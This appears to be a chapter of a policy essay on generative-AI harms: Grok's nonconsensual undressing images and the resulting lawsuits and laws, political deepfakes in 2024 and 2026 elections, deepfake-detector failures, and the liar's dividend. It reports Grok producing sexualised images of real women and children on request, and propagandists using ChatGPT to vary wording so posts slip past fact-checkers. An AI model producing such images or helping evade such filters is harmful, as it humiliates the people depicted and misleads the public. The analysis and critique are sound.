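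Before generative AI, people could have made many of these pictures with ordinary editing software, but few would have taken the trouble for a passing insult. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a bikini edit. Still, Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The targets seem to have changed too. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures, while the women in the videos Deeptrace studied were nearly all entertainers.

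### Whether Grok failed

People can agree that Grok worked and still disagree about who is to blame for the sexual images it made without consent. AI Forensics writes that "The system worked as intended". Users asked for the images in plain words and did not have to trick the software. AI Forensics treats this as a reason to hold xAI responsible, because a company can foresee what its product will do when asked directly. xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate.

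One reason to call Grok defective is that X's own rules banned nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, as DiResta and Szóka point out. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" and promised to fix bugs. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted about "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers think. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford, the images were not the result of a glitch, because xAI had designed Grok with fewer safeguards than other assistants and had ignored earlier warnings.

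Grok comes close to failing even in the narrower sense that its maker left out an available safeguard that would probably have prevented the harm. CIR's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording that a platform could easily have blocked. Competitors' tools refused comparable requests. The share of revealing images also fell sharply once X began to act, although fading interest and the charge for access may explain part of the drop.

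But a company can leave out a safeguard on purpose. Indicator cites a CNN report that, at a meeting shortly before the surge, Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation. If that is right, Grok's behaviour followed from what its owner wanted, even where it broke the owner's published rules.

### The lawsuit over Grok's design

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, asking the court to treat Grok's missing safeguards as a product defect. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She also alleges that Grok made many more such images after promising to stop.

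Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* explains that New York law would require St. Clair to show that xAI marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. CIR's findings would help her on that question, because other users would lose little if undressing requests were filtered.

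Suing over the tool may also get around Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. DiResta and Szóka argue that the law does not protect a company for content it helps to develop, such as photographs that Grok alters.

Other parts of the test are less favorable to her. The definition Baldocchi quotes covers a product in a condition its consumer did not reasonably expect, and one that is unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The people who used Grok to undress women got what they expected. xAI could also argue that Grok was never intended for undressing strangers, although that argument would be harder to defend if the company could foresee the misuse.

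xAI's reported answer so far concerns where St. Clair may sue. It moved her case to federal court and filed its own suit in northern Texas, alleging that she had breached X's terms by suing in New York. Even asking Grok to delete the images might commit a victim to Musk's preferred court, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. St. Clair called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", as Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records.

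In July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer to Texas of a case over Grok's sexual images while the plaintiff asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Grok is defective, a question that a California court may reach sooner. In September a judge there declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action with similar claims, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

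### Defences in the tool and defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model, because whether a capability does harm often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a persuasive email could be used for marketing or phishing, and the model that writes it has no information about which, so a mail filter is a better place to stop the attack. More broadly, they favour strengthening society's ability to withstand harm over relying on keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it.

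The argument fits Grok poorly. Much of the missing context was on the page, where the user was replying to someone else's photograph and asking for her clothes to be removed. Software could not have confirmed whether she consented, but it could have refused by default. xAI owned both the generator and the network that published its output, so there was no independent platform to catch the image. A moderator who removed a picture an hour later would have been too late to stop the woman and her followers from seeing it. Teaching the public to spot fakes would not have helped either, since the request often appeared directly above the image and showed that it was fake.

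Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds in a narrower form, because it is about models, and a filter that checks requests before they reach the model is arguably part of the surrounding product. Their argument is also much stronger for software that people run on their own computers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models customised to produce likenesses of real people. Nobody can add a safeguard to the copies already in circulation, so the remaining places to intervene include app stores, search engines, advertising and payments.

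### What the law has changed

In their 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that existing defences against this abuse were inadequate. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Victims still have to find and report the images, and Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal. DiResta and Szóka note that the act does not require Grok to stop users from uploading the same photograph and altering it again.

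The act gives victims no right to damages. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let them collect $150,000 to $250,000 from people who knowingly make or distribute such images. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

Britain has gone further by making it a crime to create a nonconsensual sexual deepfake, even if the creator never shares it. But enforcement against the services looks weak. Of the 163 nudify sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain in April 2026, only two checked users' ages, although British law has required pornography sites to do so since July 2025. In the European Union, AI Forensics found in January that the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching without "appropriate safeguards from the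 outset", according to IBTimes UK.

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, with the US Justice Department's support. The judge refused a preliminary injunction and called the ban "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology", as Klasfeld reported in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) was unsympathetic to xAI but criticised the law as too broad.

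## Political fakes and the denial of real evidence

The usual fear about political fakes is that voters will believe them, whereas a sexual deepfake humiliates the person it shows even if nobody believes it. Many people expected a flood of political fakes in 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in countries holding major elections. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 deepfakes recorded in that year's elections and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Raji and colleagues had suspected two years earlier that the threat of generated misinformation was overhyped, but they had no such set of cases to check.

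### The 78 cases

The cases came from the WIRED AI Elections Project, which tracked known uses of AI to make political content worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor classed a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make people believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something they never said. They counted parody, openly AI-assisted campaigning and chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions as non-deceptive.

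They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. They first wrote that most of the AI use was not deceptive, then corrected this because 39 is exactly half. Without the four financial scams, the count is 39 of 74, a slim majority. Some of the non-deceptive uses were helpful. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

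Sorting cases by intent does not show whether the AI worked. Nobody meant to deceive the voters who got wrong answers from chatbots, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame the chatbots' limitations. These harms came from failure, but they fall in the half of the data without deceptive intent, which sounds harmless. Chatbots now do fairly well on such questions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Even a 5% error rate matters if it sends someone to the wrong polling place, but only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election.

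### What the fakes would have cost without AI

For each of the 39 deceptive items, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the cost of hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make something similar. In no case was it more than a few hundred dollars. One video on WIRED's list featured a hired actor and no AI.

Cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI, were also much more common than AI-made ones. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 American election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. These ratios compare numbers of items, so they don't measure how many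 people saw or believed each kind.

The best-known AI fake of the year was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the call was a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning them personally. Existing rules against such calls applied whether or not the caller used AI, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million.

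The cost estimates help in judging how much AI added, but they are little help in judging how much harm the fakes did. A forged recording that would have cost $300 to make by hand can still mislead people. Price is also only one obstacle to making a fake without AI. A forger has to find an impersonator who will agree to take part and who may talk about it afterwards, whereas cloning software involves nobody else. The argument from low cost is weaker still for large batches. At $200 each, 300 fake videos would cost $60,000, which is more than most volunteers could afford, though a political party could.

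The list of 78 may also be incomplete, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They note that the German Marshall Fund's list of election deepfakes, which covers a longer period, has 133 entries, a similar order of magnitude. But two lists built from public reports could easily miss the same cases, such as a recording that circulated only in private WhatsApp groups.

### Distribution and demand

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* is that the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, and that AI had not changed this. Anyone can write a false story, but getting a million people to read it is much harder, so their argument doesn't depend on the exact number of fakes.

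The 2024 essay also argued that people look for information that fits what they already believe, and are less sceptical when they find it. A false story therefore succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message. They will accept a crude fake, and people on the other side will reject even a polished one, so producing more fakes mostly increases competition for the attention of the same small group of partisans. Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument applies best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

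Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, agree that deceptive deepfakes were rare in 2024 but dispute the reasons. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, around both countries' elections that year. Indian creators said they feared arrest, defamation suits and losing reputations they had spent years building, so many made their use of AI obvious. One consultant had his images drawn to look cartoonish and found that supporters who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real.

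Daepp and colleagues report that people with money had little trouble distributing content. Campaigns could hire influencers, pay content farms to post for them, or message voters directly on encrypted apps. The interviews also revealed uses of AI other than deepfakes. One influencer described using ChatGPT to write many differently worded captions for the same campaign, because fact-checkers notice when accounts post identical text. In Taiwan, people who track foreign propaganda had long looked for mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to the traditional ones used on the island, and AI helps propagandists avoid them.

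This is a problem for the claim that AI lowers only the cost of production. If varied wording gets a post past a spam filter, cheaper production has also improved distribution. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a clearer case from October 2026, in which OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. The operatives aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them because the writing seemed authentic, which put the stories in front of those outlets' readers.

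None of this shows that the propaganda changed anyone's mind. Daepp and colleagues interviewed mostly experts and people in the trade, and few ordinary members of the audience. They interviewed creators only in India, so the evidence about what restrains creators may not apply elsewhere. Still, their account helps explain why fraud and sexual deepfakes spread more widely than political ones. A fraudster is already committing a crime and has no reputation to protect, and the makers of undressing apps often operate where the law is unclear or unenforced.

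### Hungary and the American midterms in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the demand argument worked best for close races. Hungary's election in April 2026 was a harder test because the governing party, Fidesz, had a large advantage in reach. TVP World reported that Fidesz circulated AI videos warning that a change of government could bring war, including one that showed a fictional battlefield execution. A group supporting Fidesz targeted the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, with unlabelled AI videos, some of them deepfakes of him. The group spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube promotion, according to The Sun Malaysia. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos.

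Fidesz lost heavily, and Magyar's party won enough seats to change the constitution (Teczár, 2026). The Hungarian research institute Political Capital found that Fidesz had published two to three times as much as its rival on some platforms but drew less engagement. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, despite the campaign's warnings. These findings fit the view that supply does not create demand, but they can't show that the videos had no effect, since Fidesz might have lost by more without them.

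In the United States, AI moved into ordinary paid advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. Total spending on political advertising had passed $10 billion by late October, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), so AI ads accounted for less than 2% of it.

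The details about the ads below come from Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), except the timing of the Texas label, which Dale Leal reports.

| Target | What the AI scene showed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Georgia | Ossoff getting beauty treatments | None, and Georgia law requires none |
| Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan | A board game with cards such as "Celebrate 9/11" | Written and spoken |
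| James Talarico, Texas | Talarico drawing on a Bible in crayon | On-screen label after 20 seconds |
| Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania | Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centres | The fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad |

Several of these would be hard to classify under the rule for the 78 cases. Dale Leal writes that the Texas ad uses remarks Talarico had made in the past, but puts them in a scene that never happened and eventually labels it. A viewer could know the scene is artificial and still get a false idea of what Talarico said and when.

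Campaigns may also be less afraid of being caught. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found that 69% of the 164 AI ads it had identified by early September carried no disclaimer. The lack of a disclaimer does not necessarily mean that an ad was meant to pass as real, and some of these ads used AI only to enhance their pictures. But PolitiFact reports signs that campaigns are less worried about a backlash than they were in 2025, partly because President Trump's administration regularly uses AI imagery.

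The ads did not sway voters, according to the headline of Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won, though as in Hungary, the result alone cannot rule out a smaller effect. Both elections had far more AI content than those of 2024, yet in each, the side that relied on it most did not win. The generators made the scenes that the campaigns ordered, but the campaigns' plan to win votes with them seems to have failed. The people shown in the ads have a complaint whether or not the ads changed votes. Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate in Kentucky, told Solender that he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance.

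### When the detector fails

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, is concerned more with whether anyone can establish that a recording is real than with elections. Since March 2023 it has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious material from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to forensic experts. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) concludes from the force's cases that realistic generators are outpacing detection. It also says that false claims that real footage is AI-made are increasing even faster than AI manipulation, but it gives no figures for either trend.

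WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that detection tools produced no reliable result in 36% of the cases the Force analysed. The Force's experts have some of the best tools available, so a journalist using a free website would probably do worse. But the 36% is not an error rate for detectors in general, because people presumably send the Force cases they could not settle themselves. A tool that gives no answer also does less damage than one that gives a wrong answer.

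The causes mostly come down to a mismatch between the material that developers used to train the detectors and the material that people send in:

- Compression. Social networks and messaging apps shrink files, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. Filming a screen erases more. One clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran reached the Force as a recording of security footage playing on a monitor.
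- Language. Detectors did poorly on audio in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which were missing from their training data.
- Faces. Developers built many detectors to analyse faces, so they are little use on explosions, fires or night-time fighting. Training sets also consist largely of white faces, and a video of a Ghanaian politician gave uncertain results partly because of his darker skin.

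Wojciak and anlen describe a case from Georgia in which a detector wrongly flagged a video as AI-made. Someone had presented the video as evidence in legal proceedings against protesters. The Force's experts found that blurred sections and a red circle marking an important part of the picture had triggered the result. Both were ordinary edits meant to direct attention, not signs of deception. If a court had simply accepted the detector's result, it might have thrown out genuine evidence. That would have helped the protesters in this case, but the same mistake could discredit footage of police violence.

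Nobody had used AI to make that video, but the mistake still depended partly on generators that work, because there would have been little reason to run the video through an AI detector if no generator could produce convincing footage. The mistake also depended on the detector failing, since it would have raised no alarm if it had recognised a red circle as a red circle.

The same combination can let a fake through. Someone could clone a minister's voice and release a recording of the minister ordering an attack, with enough background noise to defeat the detector a journalist relies on. The generator would have worked as its user intended, but the detector would have failed. A better detector might prevent some of the harm, although the minister's enemies might believe the recording anyway. If an incident database allows only one cause per entry, the person recording the case would have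 to choose between misuse and failure.

Vendors who present such detectors as reliable tests of authenticity are selling something close to AI snake oil. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a case from Mexico in which journalists ran an original photograph and an altered version through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one tool flagged the original as manipulated. Cropping an AI-made image was enough to change another detector's result from fake to authentic.

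*TRIED* is WITNESS's proposed standard for judging detectors. Under it, a detector should perform well on the poor-quality files that people actually share, explain its results, be affordable to those who need it, work equally well across languages and skin tones, stay up to date, and fit in with other ways of checking. The last criterion matters because the Force often uses other methods alongside detectors to settle a case. For example, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was genuine by studying its rhythm and grammar.

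The "failures" in WITNESS's essay *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) are those of detectors. The essay disputes the relieved view that AI had done little harm in 2024 because it had not swung elections. WITNESS does not address the claim that AI harm comes mainly from systems that fail. Its casework provides evidence for and against that claim, since it documents both working generators and failing detectors, but WITNESS does not estimate which does more harm.

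### The liar's dividend

Someone who wants to discredit a real recording may not need AI. During an election campaign in Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a video of him making controversial promises was a deepfake. The footage had several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter, which anlen considered almost impossible to fake with the AI of the time. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic. They still found it hard to make the case, because an expert who finds no trace of manipulation has nothing to point to.

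Researchers call the advantage that the candidate was after the liar's dividend. It only requires the audience to believe that convincing fakes exist. Better generators make the excuse more plausible, and campaign ads full of deepfakes and news reports about deepfakes probably do too. The excuse is also free and takes a few seconds to make, while experts may take days to reply. Politicians denied embarrassing recordings before generative AI existed. WITNESS does not report how many Ghanaians believed the candidate's denial.

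The liar's dividend does not fit neatly on either side of the argument about the failure thesis. In the Ghana case, no AI system malfunctioned, but the candidate did not use one to do harm, so the case is not misuse in the usual sense. He relied on the reputation of systems that other people had built and used. The case counts against the thesis because that reputation rests on generators that work, though an exaggerated reputation would have helped him just as much.

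Narayanan and Kapoor list the liar's dividend, along with nonconsensual sexual images, as an important challenge, but set it aside because their essay is about political misinformation. That separation is hard to maintain, because they define misinformation as outright false information, which includes a politician's claim that a genuine video is a deepfake. Their demand argument still applies to such a claim, since the politician's supporters will be the readiest to believe it, but their cost argument does not, because the politician would have to tell a different lie if AI did not exist.

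Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with WITNESS about detection. In their 2023 summary, they wrote that detecting AI content, like watermarking it, would not work and would solve "a non-problem". WITNESS's cases support the claim that detection would not work more than the claim that it addresses a non-problem. Knowing that AI made a cartoon of a disliked candidate changes little for a voter who shares it. But a fact-checker in Ghana or a court in Georgia has to decide whether a particular recording is real, which is a problem even when the recording is genuine.
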